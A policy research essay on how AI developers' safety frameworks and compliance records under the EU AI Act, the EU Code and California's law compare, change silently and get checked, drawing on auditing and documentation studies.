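Most of the text serves both regimes. It covers four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It also describes OpenAI's safeguards, security and incident response. OpenAI treats the EU's model report and California's transparency report as the same document. Its definition of severe harm includes roughly the state laws' threshold for a catastrophe.

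A few passages are there only for the EU, which suggests that a company can divide its duties by jurisdiction even within one document. OpenAI will decide every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update, and the board of its Irish subsidiary will oversee systemic risk. If OpenAI finds that it hasn't followed the framework, it will write a remediation plan, but it promises this only for the EU Code.

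OpenAI also included the section on manipulation because of the Code, since the state laws don't cover that risk. Californians can read it anyway, which gives the Brussels effect some support. But it is the least detailed part of the document. OpenAI defines three tiers of capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, and calls its approach to that risk "exploratory".

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before California's law took effect. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) presents the framework as the company's document for that law "and other regulatory requirements". Two months later, Anthropic named New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code among the rules it addresses through this framework and other public documents. The December announcement listed the risks of cyberattacks,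 weapons, sabotage and loss of control. In March 2026, Anthropic added provisional tiers for harmful manipulation, so it now covers the same four risks as OpenAI.

Google has kept one framework for everything. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) opens without naming any law it is meant to satisfy, but parts of it would suit the EU Code well. Google will review the framework at least once a year and check whether the company has followed it. It will also reassess a model if new capabilities could "materially undermine" the reasons for accepting its risks. OpenAI describes its European duty in nearly the same words.

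Google's public framework is weaker than its legal duties. In it, Google says it "aim[s] to share" information with governments if a model reaches a critical threshold and poses a material risk that Google hasn't reduced. The framework doesn't mention that Google, as a signatory of the Code, has to send the AI Office its model reports whether or not those conditions are met.

xAI rewrote its framework to fit a second regime. xAI (2025) stated in December that the document complied with California's act, and the June version by xAI (2026) takes some of its terms from the EU Code. Louis Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute compared the two texts. As Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, shows, xAI had been willing to release a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. The June version replaces this limit with general criteria and a "margin of security".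 One lie in two was hardly a strict limit, but an outsider could check it. The new wording is closer to the EU's and tells the public less, although xAI may have given the AI Office more detail.

| Developer | Main document for the law | Apparently added for the EU Code | Separate voluntary policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | Manipulation; six-monthly checks of model reports; remediation plans; Irish board | Yes |
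| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | Tiers for manipulation | Yes |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | Nothing labelled as such | No |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | Terms and criteria for accepting risk | No |

These documents have come to cover many of the same subjects. Their thresholds still differ, so an official couldn't tell which company's model was more dangerous just by comparing tiers.

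### Legal promises and voluntary ones

OpenAI's voluntary policy is the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still calls the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. These policies are separate from the frameworks that large developers publish under California's act, which the state requires them to follow. A promise that appears only in a voluntary policy may not be enforceable in the same way.

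Anthropic heavily revised its voluntary policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company dropped its commitment to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, because it thought rivals would overtake it. It also removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations from the policy. The law may be why its compliance framework still covers these risks, but no state law requires a commitment to pause development.

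Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to think an honest policy was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also welcomed Anthropic's new Risk Reports, which come out every three to six months and cover all its public models and some internal ones. The contents seem broadly similar to what California and the EU require companies to file in confidence, but Anthropic publishes its reports voluntarily, so the public learns more from them than from the legally required filings.

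Microsoft, by contrast, used to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months, but in February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve. It wrote in its changelog that it wanted to "align with regulatory obligations". The EU Code requires an assessment once a year, so Microsoft replaced its own stricter practice with something close to the legal minimum. This is only one clause at one company, but it is the kind of change that critics of convergence predict.

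California's law has led to one public dispute over a framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that state officials would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. OpenAI published its separate legal framework less than four months later. There is no evidence that the dispute caused this, but the dispute shows why a company might want to keep its ambitions out of a document that the state can enforce.

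*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls the separation unnecessary and tentatively welcomes Google's decision to keep one text. A single framework is easier to follow and doesn't leave the public guessing which promises count, but it also gives lawyers a reason to soften every promise in it. The post also criticises Google's new governance section, which doesn't specify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

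### Changes that companies don't point out

A framework is less useful to an inspector if the company can loosen it without anyone noticing. Both the EU Code and California's law require companies to explain their revisions. Zhu measured how much a reader could learn from those explanations.

The unit of the study is a commitment, meaning any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, whether with "must" or only with "may". Zhu matched each commitment in one version of a framework to its counterpart in the next. A change counts as material if it alters the commitment's scope, its trigger, who has to act, how strong the obligation is, what the company discloses, or what follows from a result. Each material change then goes into one of three groups, according to what someone who read only the company's own account would know:

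- **Announced.** The reader would know that the commitment changed and in which direction. Meta's changelog states that its measure for high-risk models went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".
- **Partly announced.** The account mentions the topic but not what happened to it. Google used to define one threshold as AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", over 2020–2024 rates. It deleted the figure while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions.
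- **Silent.** The account doesn't mention the change. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version contained only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and none of the twelve items in the changelog mentioned this.

Zhu collected every available public version from the twelve developers, but only seven had published more than one. Those seven provided twelve pairs of consecutive versions and 710 commitments. Eight of the pairs had some account of the revision, and they contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 partly announced. The strict standard counts partly announced changes as silent, which makes 252 of the 392 changes silent, or 64%. The lenient standard counts only the 118, or 30%.

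These rates leave out xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as silent would raise the rates to 71% and 43%.

Long explanations didn't help much. Anthropic's account of its February revision ran to about 14,000 words, yet 67% of the changes were silent under the strict standard. Microsoft listed six items for 21 material changes, and 86% of them were silent. Companies that listed more separate items tended to have lower silent rates, though eight pairs are too few to be sure. Redlines, which are copies of the new text with every edit marked, did work. Anthropic has published them for five of its revisions but not for the largest. In the one redlined pair that Zhu traced, all five material changes were visible, while Anthropic's two written summaries left out or obscured two of them.

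Zhu also found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments (230 of 306) weakened, removed or relocated them. That figure excludes 173 new commitments that companies added in the same revisions. Counting those additions as changes lowers the share to 48%. An addition doesn't necessarily make up for a loss, since a promise to publish a glossary wouldn't replace a promise to pause. But the figures don't show that the frameworks became weaker overall.

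Whether weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings also depends on the standard. Under the strict one, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Under the lenient one, the figures are 33% and 30%, and the difference could easily be chance. Companies seem to mention a topic about equally often whether they weaken or strengthen something, but they are less likely to make clear that they have weakened it. Zhu thinks this fits Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling, but doesn't claim that anyone hid the changes on purpose.

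California's duty to justify revisions hasn't visibly changed this. The strict rate was 60% for the three pairs completed before January 2026 and 67% for the five completed afterwards. When Anthropic welcomed the law, it wrote that such commitments now "can't be abandoned quietly", but these figures show no sign of the improvement supporters would hope for. The rise itself means little, because each group is small and covers different companies.

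The study's main weakness is that Claude models helped with the coding and no human apart from Zhu coded anything independently. A Claude model helped with the first pass through all 710 commitments, Zhu then checked 244 of them individually, and the later checks relied on other runs of Claude models. Anthropic makes these models, and its policies supply two of the twelve pairs. When two further Claude models coded a sample of fifty, they agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material. On whether a company had announced a change, agreement was about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

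Most of that disagreement was over whether a case counted as announced or partly announced. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, so the lenient rate is less reliable. Zhu has released the texts and the codes, and a few human readers could resolve much of the disagreement in a week or two.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's compliance framework has a changelog listing all three revisions since December. Zhu could not check it against the earlier texts because they were no longer on the company's portal. According to the changelog, the June and July revisions changed some thresholds and terms to match the latest Responsible Scaling Policy, so the legal document has followed the voluntary policy at least on these points.

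### How the frameworks and disclosures score

Two companies could disclose their revisions equally openly and still have frameworks of very different quality. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve developers' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice among the twelve for each criterion would score 52%.

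A record combining the best parts of every company's framework would score roughly 52%, while a record limited to what all the frameworks share could score no higher than the lowest company's 8%. Companies could improve their frameworks a great deal by copying from one another, but even the best composite would miss nearly half of what the benchmark covers.

The benchmark is debatable because nuclear engineers have decades of accident data, while a developer can't estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened with the same confidence. A low score means a framework is far from established practice elsewhere, but doesn't by itself mean the company's models are more dangerous. The scores are also going out of date quickly, as six of the twelve developers have revised their frameworks since the study came out in December 2025, according to Zhu's list of versions.

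A team led from Stanford runs the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers a wider range of disclosures, including training data, computing power and how people use the models. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024 (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2024). In the next edition, the average was about 41 (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

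Part of the fall may come from changes to the index. The team designed new indicators for 2025, so a company that disclosed the same facts in both years could have received a lower score. Fewer companies also prepared their own reports. All 14 developers in the 2024 index had done so, but in 2025 the team approached 23 companies, received reports from seven, and compiled six more itself. A company that answers the questions directly can supply facts that the team wouldn't find on its website. The 17-point drop is therefore weak evidence that companies have become more secretive, but there is certainly no steady improvement.

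IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while the other twelve companies averaged about 36. Yet IBM isn't on METR's list of twelve developers with a frontier safety framework. A company can be very open about its data and training while publishing no plan for catastrophic risks, so a single transparency score would poorly summarize what an inspector can find out.

### Templates that many organisations fill in

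Frameworks are hard to compare partly because each company chooses its own layout. Some governments and international bodies have tried a fixed set of questions instead.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a voluntary reporting scheme under the Hiroshima process, a code of conduct for advanced AI that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. Any organisation may answer its questionnaire, and the OECD publishes the replies. By September 2025, when the OECD analysed the first round, 20 organisations had taken part. Because the scheme is open to everyone, there is no fixed group from which to calculate a participation rate.

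Most of the form's questions call for descriptions. One is about how organisations test whether a system is ready to move beyond development, and an organisation can answer it fully without giving a single test result, so most answers will be at depth 1. In its 28-page report, Google writes that it "may use additional external evaluators" if it needs another signal about a model's capabilities, but a reader can't check whether it did so for any particular model. The report also links to version 2.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework, which Google has since replaced twice.

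Companies can easily reuse answers like this across regimes. OpenAI's legal framework says the company "may solicit" input from external experts, and Google's framework is similarly noncommittal. Anthropic lists its compliance framework as one of the ways it meets the Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments. Reuse saves work and does no harm if the original text is good, but copying vague text into another template brings it to more readers without giving them anything more to check.

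The EU's template for training data is more specific. Since August 2025, a developer that puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to publish a summary of its training data. Developers have until August 2027 to do this for models that were already on the market. In the template, they list the main public datasets, state whether they used licensed, user or synthetic data, and describe how they respected copyright opt-outs. For data collected from the web, larger companies list the top 10% of domains, ranked by how much content they took from each.

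A newspaper can look for its website on that list. If the site isn't there, the newspaper can't tell whether the developer didn't use its articles or its site was among the other 90%. Developers report the size of their text data in one of three broad bands. The middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text roughly the length of a short word), so one model in it could have had ten thousand times as much text as another. This information is enough to start a copyright complaint in some cases, but far too little to investigate why a model behaves badly.

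The share of developers that have published a summary is hard to work out, because they post the summaries on their own websites and nobody has to keep a public list of every general-purpose model sold in the EU. A developer with no summary may be breaking the law, or it may have only older models, for which it has another eight months to comply.

New York City's law on hiring tools has given researchers the most data. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found bias audits from 18 employers, or 5%, and the required notices to applicants from 13, or 3%. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. The public therefore can't tell whether an employer with no audit online has no such tool, has decided that its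 tool doesn't count, or has ignored the law.

The published audits are at depth 2 and fairly easy to compare, because the city prescribes the calculation. But an employer whose tool produced embarrassing ratios has an incentive to conclude that the law doesn't cover it. The published ratios may therefore come disproportionately from tools that did well, and their average would be a poor guide to hiring software in general.

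The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how the city had enforced the law up to mid-2025. The city's consumer protection department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. When the auditors phoned the city's helpline to ask about hiring tools, operators sent three-quarters of the calls to the wrong place. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

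| Record | Organisations that could or should have filed | Filed | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety framework | 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments | 12 (60%) | Whether the company's promises change, if the old versions are still available |
| Report for the 2025 transparency index | 23 companies approached | 7 (30%) | Facts about data, computing power and use, where the company gives them |
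| OECD questionnaire | Any organisation | 20 | Mostly descriptions of procedures |
| EU summary of training data | Developers of new general-purpose models | No reliable count | Main datasets and the most heavily used websites |
| New York City bias audit | Some unknown part of 391 employers | 18 (5% of all 391) | Selection rates and impact ratios by group |

The only legal duty in the table with a measurable rate has the lowest rate. The comparison isn't quite fair, because frontier developers are famous companies with large policy staffs, while the 391 employers were ordinary firms, many of which may have had nothing to file. Still, a precise public template and a fine for ignoring it weren't enough in New York. City inspectors missed most of what state auditors found on the same websites, which suggests that poor inspection was at least as serious a problem as the template.

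### Records that stay confidential

All of this evidence comes from documents that companies chose or had to publish. The most detailed records on frontier models go to officials in confidence. OpenAI may have defined precise tiers for manipulation in the confidential version it sent to EU officials, in which case the public summary understates its work. That version could also be vague, and outsiders cannot check.

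The AI Office could answer some of these questions without any new law. It receives each updated framework, so it could calculate Zhu's rate for every signatory and see whether the changes companies leave out of their public accounts are also missing from the accounts they send to officials. It could also check whether a company's Californian and European documents describe the same thresholds for the same model.

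The effect on harm is much harder to observe. A researcher would need to compare similar developers with and without these records, but nearly all the leading developers began publishing frameworks within about two years of each other, while their models were becoming more capable. None of the states has published incident totals yet. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that most risk management by AI companies is still voluntary. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed. It is too early to tell whether any of these documents has prevented an accident, because companies have been filing in California for less than a year and the AI Office gained its enforcement powers only four months ago.

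## Experiments and surveys on how records are written and checked

A company that publishes fuller records may also employ more careful engineers, so comparing published documents can't show what the records themselves change. An experiment avoids this problem because researchers randomly assign who gets a record, or how somebody checks it, and then compare the results. The experiments on AI records have mostly tested engineers. The best trial of checkers took place in factories in Gujarat, in western India.

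### Do datasheets help engineers notice problems?

Winecoff and Bogen describe an experiment on dataset documentation from Boyd's doctoral dissertation, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020). Boyd gave 23 machine-learning engineers a task with several ethical problems built in. In the task, a jewellery chain wanted cameras that would recognise repeat thieves and spot "suspicious behaviour". The engineers had about 25 minutes to decide whether and how to use a set of photographs, thinking aloud as they worked. Boyd had picked the 171 sample photographs so that 71% appeared to show men and 89% white people, which could make the system less accurate for everyone else.

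Eleven engineers, chosen at random, also received a datasheet, which answers standard questions about a dataset's origin, contents and suitable uses.

| | With a datasheet | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 11 | 12 |
| Raised an ethical problem unprompted | 7 (64%) | 4 (33%) |
| Raised one only in the interview afterwards | 3 | 8 |
| Never raised one | 1 | 0 |

The gap is large, but the groups are tiny. If datasheets had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this big in their favour about 15% of the time. The engineers also worked in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when bias in policing was in the news every day.

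Boyd had written two of the problems into the datasheet: most of the people in the photographs were white men, and they might not have agreed to publication. Some engineers may therefore have repeated what they had just read. That would still be useful at work, but only if whoever writes the record knows about the problem and admits it. The one engineer who never raised a problem had a datasheet but didn't read it.

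A question can also be informative when the answer is no. One engineer joked through several answers, treating the questions as irrelevant to the task, then reached one asking whether anyone had analysed the dataset's effect on the people in it. No one had, and the engineer began to feel uncomfortable. A common-core record that omitted this question would not have prompted that concern.

### Getting people to write more

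Avinash Bhat and colleagues (2023) tried to improve the records themselves. In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, they studied model cards, which are short public documents on a model's uses, performance and limits. They found that real cards fell far short of the original proposal, and built a tool that prompts data scientists for missing sections as they write code. The tool improved the documentation in a small laboratory study, but the researchers did not test whether readers of the improved cards would catch more faults.

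The largest study of model cards, *Systematic Analysis of 32,111 AI Model Cards Characterizes Documentation Practice in AI* by Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024), examined cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the section on training most often, and the sections on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact least. So although the cards share a format, an inspector would find the least information under the headings that matter most for safety.

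Liang's team also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and found that adding the cards was moderately associated with higher weekly downloads. That gives developers a commercial reason to write cards. But people may download a model because its card explains how to install it, so the result is of very little use to a regulator.

In a 2022 study, *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, researchers asked 14 practitioners at one large technology company to answer questions from a datasheet. The practitioners generally didn't connect the questions with responsible AI, and they struggled to work out what someone unfamiliar with their data would need to know.

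Templates for the EU Act have had a similar test. In *TechOps*, Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues (2025) wrote three linked templates for the Act's technical documentation, covering data, models and finished applications. They revised the templates after interviews with 15 people, mostly researchers and developers, and tried them on three examples. One was a model that outlines people's bodies in photographs so that an online shop can recommend clothing sizes. Its record showed a statistically significant difference in accuracy between body shapes, although the average error for the worst-served shapes was smaller than that of a trained person with a tape measure. A developer who reused the model would know to test the whole size-recommendation system for the same weakness.

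The interviews reveal more about the people who write technical files than about the templates. Thirteen of the 15 people interviewed didn't know what the Act required them to document. Eight worried about entering the same information in several places, so the team marked the fields that an author can copy from another template. Two didn't see why anyone would want a record of a model's training settings, and some wanted to know what they could leave out to protect trade secrets.

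Lucaj and colleagues conclude that the templates can support regulatory oversight, but their study had no comparison group, and none of the 15 participants worked for a regulator. Developers found the templates usable but sometimes overwhelming, and an authority might still reject the files.

### Records drafted by AI

Several of the people interviewed for *TechOps* wanted software to fill in the templates. Language models can already do some of this. In *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards*, Jiarui Liu and colleagues (2024) collected about 4,800 model cards and 1,400 data cards and built a system that drafts new ones. It searches a model's research paper and code pages for relevant passages, and a language model uses them to write the card. Liu and colleagues report that the drafts were more complete, objective and faithful to the sources than cards written by people.

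Current models would probably write better drafts than those of 2024, but such a drafting system still depends on what somebody has already written down. If nobody tested the hiring tool on people returning from parental leave, the honest entry is "not tested". A system that scores well for completeness may instead produce a fluent paragraph about fairness, without the kind of plain "no" that made the engineer in Boyd's experiment uneasy.

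Liu's team compared the text of the cards, so their results don't show whether inspectors would find more or fewer faults with AI drafts. AI drafting also weakens the main argument for shared records. If software can organise the same evidence into five different files in a few minutes, five formats cost a company little more than one, and regulators have less reason to give up their own questions.

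### The same form with a different auditor

In Gujarat, plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which the researchers worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for 233 of 473 plants, chosen at random.

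The auditors of these plants measured the same pollutants and filled in the same report form as before. The differences were in how they got the work and what happened afterwards:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports matched the repeat measurements.

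Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles of soot and dust). The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Most of the false readings were just under the limit. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Auditors who worked under both arrangements at the same time also reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

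The plants' emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with those of the other plants. If emissions followed a bell curve, a drop of that size would make a plant in the middle of the range cleaner than about 58% of plants. The reductions came mainly from the dirtiest plants.

This trial is the closest test of whether a record's value depends on its form or on the checker's incentives, and the results strongly favour incentives. Before the trial, the regulator already had a standard report from every plant, with the same measurements in the same units, which is what supporters of convergence want. The reports were easy to compare, but many were false, and redesigning the form would not have corrected them.

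The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Random assignment without the repeat measurements might have achieved much less. It's also easier to recheck a chimney than an AI model, because two engineers with the same equipment should get similar readings, whereas two experts may disagree about how to measure fairness in a hiring tool. The lesson applies best to records at depth 3. In Illinois, developers will choose and pay their own auditors, which is closer to the trial's old arrangement than to its new one.

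More checking doesn't always help. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo and colleagues increased inspections at randomly chosen plants in Gujarat. These plants were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited for violations, but their average emissions did not fall significantly. The extra inspections were assigned at random, whereas inspectors using their own judgment were better at finding the extreme polluters. An authority that reads every AI file equally closely might waste time in the same way. Standard fields could help it choose which files to examine more closely, provided someone has checked that the entries are true.

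### What the records cost

Companies' main argument for shared records is cost, and the best-known figures come from the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2021), written for the draft Act. The European Commission Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* breaks costs down by AI application. The Board reviews the quality of such assessments and at first gave the Commission's a negative opinion. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), published with the proposal to amend the Act, repeats the main figure and uses another for paperwork alone.

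| Estimate | Amount | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements, once | €6,000–7,000 | Each high-risk application |
| Meeting the requirements, recurring | €5,000–8,000 | Each high-risk application |
| Verification | €3,000–7,500 | Some high-risk applications |
| Theoretical maximum for compliance, as restated in 2025 | About €10,000 | Companies that follow standard business procedures |
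| Documentation and information for users | About €8,000 | Each high-risk system |
| New quality management system | €193,000–330,000, then €71,400 a year | Companies that don't have one |

The last row comes from CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). CEPS, a Brussels think tank, did the supporting study for the Commission with two consultancies. Haataja and Bryson (2021) point out in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* that the Commission left some of the study's cost categories out of its own assessment, so the study and the assessment can't be treated as one source. The rows also rest on different assumptions and can't be added up to a total cost.

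Confusion between the two sources led to a public dispute. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, estimated that the Act would cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS replied that the Center had apparently applied a 17% compliance cost to all AI spending, even though only about a tenth of systems would be high-risk and many companies already did part of the work. The Center also put the cost for a small business at up to €400,000, probably by adding the highest set-up cost of a quality management system to a year's maintenance.

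The Center belongs to ITIF, a Washington think tank whose funders include technology companies. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), by the same author as the €400,000 figure, defends counting quality management. Commission staff reply that most AI companies already have such a system, so including it would be "misleading". Both could be right about different companies. A start-up with one hiring tool and no written procedures could spend far more than €10,000. A company with twenty high-risk systems could spread even a €330,000 set-up cost across them, at €16,500 each.

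*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes a higher range, €23,850 to €40,400 per system, to the Commission without naming a document. The Commission's 2025 paper still gives about €10,000.

If these estimates are even roughly right, company-wide procedures are the most expensive records for a newcomer. They are also the easiest to reuse, since a company's policies and staff responsibilities are much the same in Denver and Berlin. Sharing records would then save the most money on the documents an inspector can learn the least from about a particular product. The possible saving on the system's own paperwork is smaller. If three regimes each required €8,000 of documents and one file satisfied all of them, the company would save at most €16,000 per system.

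### How firm are the survey figures?

The European Commission conceded in its 2025 paper that no reliable calculations of compliance costs existed, because most of the AI Act didn't yet apply. It therefore surveyed companies that had signed the AI Pact, a pledge to meet some of the Act's requirements early. It received 44 replies, nearly half from companies with more than 750 employees. These respondents know more about compliance than most companies, but they would also benefit from lighter rules.

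A Commission estimate supported the delay of the high-risk duties. It put the average cost increase without harmonised standards at 34%, or €68–204 million a year across the EU. Of the survey respondents, 20% expected an increase of over 80%, 13.33% expected 50–80%, 26.67% expected 20–50%, and the rest gave no figure. Using 80% for the top group and the midpoint for the other two, the average is 34% only if respondents who gave no figure count as zero. Leaving them out gives 57%. The percentages fit a group of 15 or 30 respondents, so the estimate for the whole EU is probably based on the guesses of 9 or 18 companies.

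None of these figures measures what a company spends on describing the same AI system again for another authority. The nearest estimate concerns cybersecurity incidents and data breaches. In a survey by the European Cyber Security Organisation, an industry partnership whose members include security vendors, 82% of respondents said they had to notify more than one authority of an incident, and 21% said they had to notify five.

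The Commission proposed a single entry point through which a company could notify several authorities at once. It assumed that a report takes 12 hours of staff time, costs about €440, and would cost half as much through the entry point. It estimated the number of incidents from a survey by Cloudflare, which sells protection against cyberattacks. If companies reported every incident, the saving would be €41.5 million a year. For the 1,340 reports in an EU database for 2024, it would be €294,800.

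Even the halving is doubtful, because the 12 hours include working out what happened and whether the law requires a report, and a company has to do much of that once no matter how many authorities it notifies. When the Commission asked businesses what incident reporting cost them, they couldn't give a figure. They complained, more persuasively, that the people filling in the forms are often the people trying to stop the attack.

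The entry point would not change what each law requires in a report or who receives it, so it would save effort without making any record less detailed. But it doesn't cover the AI Act, so a company whose AI system caused a serious incident through a data breach would still have to report separately under the Act.

### Who reads the files

The public evidence on the readers of these records consists mostly of staffing plans. A 2021 table from the European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board allowed for 1 to 25 full-time posts in each member state and five at EU level. Many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. Several told the Commission that they were short of money and were competing with private companies for the same experts.

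These numbers allow a rough estimate of the time officials would have for each company that develops high-risk AI, such as hiring tools. The European Commission estimates that there are up to 7,425 such companies. With one post in each of 27 countries, each official would supervise 275 of them. At the Commission's figure of 2,000 working hours a year, each company would get about seven hours, including time for complaints, meetings and court cases. That might be enough to read the description of a hiring tool, but not to rerun its bias test. With 25 posts per country, each company would get about 180 hours.

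Authorities see most files only on request, and an official with seven hours per company has little reason to request one unless someone has complained. Colorado, which budgeted for 0.4 of a post, will have the same difficulty.

The Commission estimated in 2025 that the AI Office would need 53 more posts, 50 of them for enforcement, to exercise wider powers over systems built on general-purpose models. The office would then cover at least 230 AI systems, up to 100 more inside large online platforms, and hundreds of smaller ones. That is at least six or seven systems per enforcement post, much lower than the lowest national figure. The Commission argued that member states would need at least 117 posts to do the same work separately, because each would have to build up its own expertise.

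That argument supports jurisdictions sharing the scarce experts who read the records, as well as the records themselves. This would let the experts specialise, which may well be worth the risk that every jurisdiction misses the same problems.

Staff numbers don't show whether readers understand what they read. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026) argue in *MARLA* that lawyers and regulators typically can't judge whether a technical test addresses the intended legal requirement, and that engineers usually lack training in the legal concepts. Asked to show that a system is robust, an engineer will choose a benchmark and a threshold, while a lawyer will think about obligations and the state of the art. One of the team works at the AI Office, which makes the admission more interesting, but they don't measure the problem. Researchers could do so with a simple test in which they give officials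 twenty test reports, half of them on tests that measure the wrong thing, and count how many of the flawed ones the officials spot.

### The missing trial

No published experiment has compared regulators using shared records with regulators using separate ones, so the central disagreement about convergence rests on theory and on evidence from other kinds of record. Such a trial would be fairly cheap compared with the sums in the Commission's estimates.

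Researchers could build a set of hiring tools and plant one fault, such as a penalty for parental leave, in some of them. They would document each tool in three versions: three separate files, each based on one regime's questions; a single combined record; and a single common-core record. Inspectors would work in groups of three, with each member representing a different authority. The researchers would randomly assign each group one version and give every group the same number of hours. The main measure would be how often at least one inspector in a group found the fault. The researchers would also count false accusations against the sound tools, because a group that flagged every tool would otherwise score well.

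The number of groups the trial needs depends on how independent the inspectors are. In the earlier example, three regulators had a 66% chance of finding a fault with separate questions and a 30% chance with shared ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, researchers would need about 27 groups for each version. If the true figures were 50% and 40%, they would need about 385 for each version. A small trial that found no difference would therefore be weak evidence that there is none.

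A second random split could test the checker's incentives. In half of the cases, the developer would choose and pay the person who checks the file before the inspectors see it. In the other half, the researchers would assign and pay the checker and repeat some of the checker's tests, as in Gujarat. The results would show whether good checking can make up for a form with little detail, and whether a detailed form still helps when the checking is poor.

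Researchers would need to study real developers, rather than run a laboratory trial, to find out whether companies would stop looking for faults that a shared form doesn't mention. According to Buscemi and colleagues, every EU member state must have at least one regulatory sandbox by August 2027. In these programmes, companies develop and test AI under an authority's supervision. An authority could randomly assign participating companies to complete a shared form or answer its own questions, then give independent testers full access to each system a year later. Companies that volunteer for supervision are probably more careful than average, so the trial might underestimate how much others would leave out of a form that asks for little.

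## Earlier harmonised records: company accounts, medicines and environmental certificates

No one has yet tested whether shared AI records help regulators, but companies in other fields have kept harmonised records for more than twenty years. Listed companies in dozens of countries follow the same accounting rules, so the content of their accounts has converged. Drug companies use one format for applications to regulators that still decide separately. Factories hold certificates under an international environmental standard, and customers in many countries recognise them. In all three fields, researchers have had trouble separating the effect of the shared record from the effects of other changes at the time.

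### One set of accounting rules

Before 2005, an investor comparing a French company with a Dutch one usually had to allow for two sets of national accounting rules. EU law then required most listed companies to prepare their group accounts under International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS) for financial years beginning in 2005 or later. Several countries outside the EU, including Australia, switched at about the same time. IFRS determines how a company measures its income, assets and debts, but managers still make many of the estimates behind the figures.

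Researchers can't directly observe how much investors learn from a company's accounts, so many study liquidity, which is how cheaply people can trade a share. Suppose a dealer buys a share at €99.50 and sells it at €100.50. The gap, called the bid-ask spread, is 1% of the price. Dealers widen the spread when they fear a trader knows more about the company than they do, so more informative accounts should narrow it.

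Early studies found that liquidity rose when IFRS became compulsory, but Daske, Hail and colleagues (2008) warned in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting Around the World* against attributing all of the increase to IFRS. Leuz (2015) points out in *Opportunities and Challenges for Evidence-Informed Standard Setting and Regulation* that the European Commission still cited such research as evidence that IFRS had made it cheaper for companies to raise capital.

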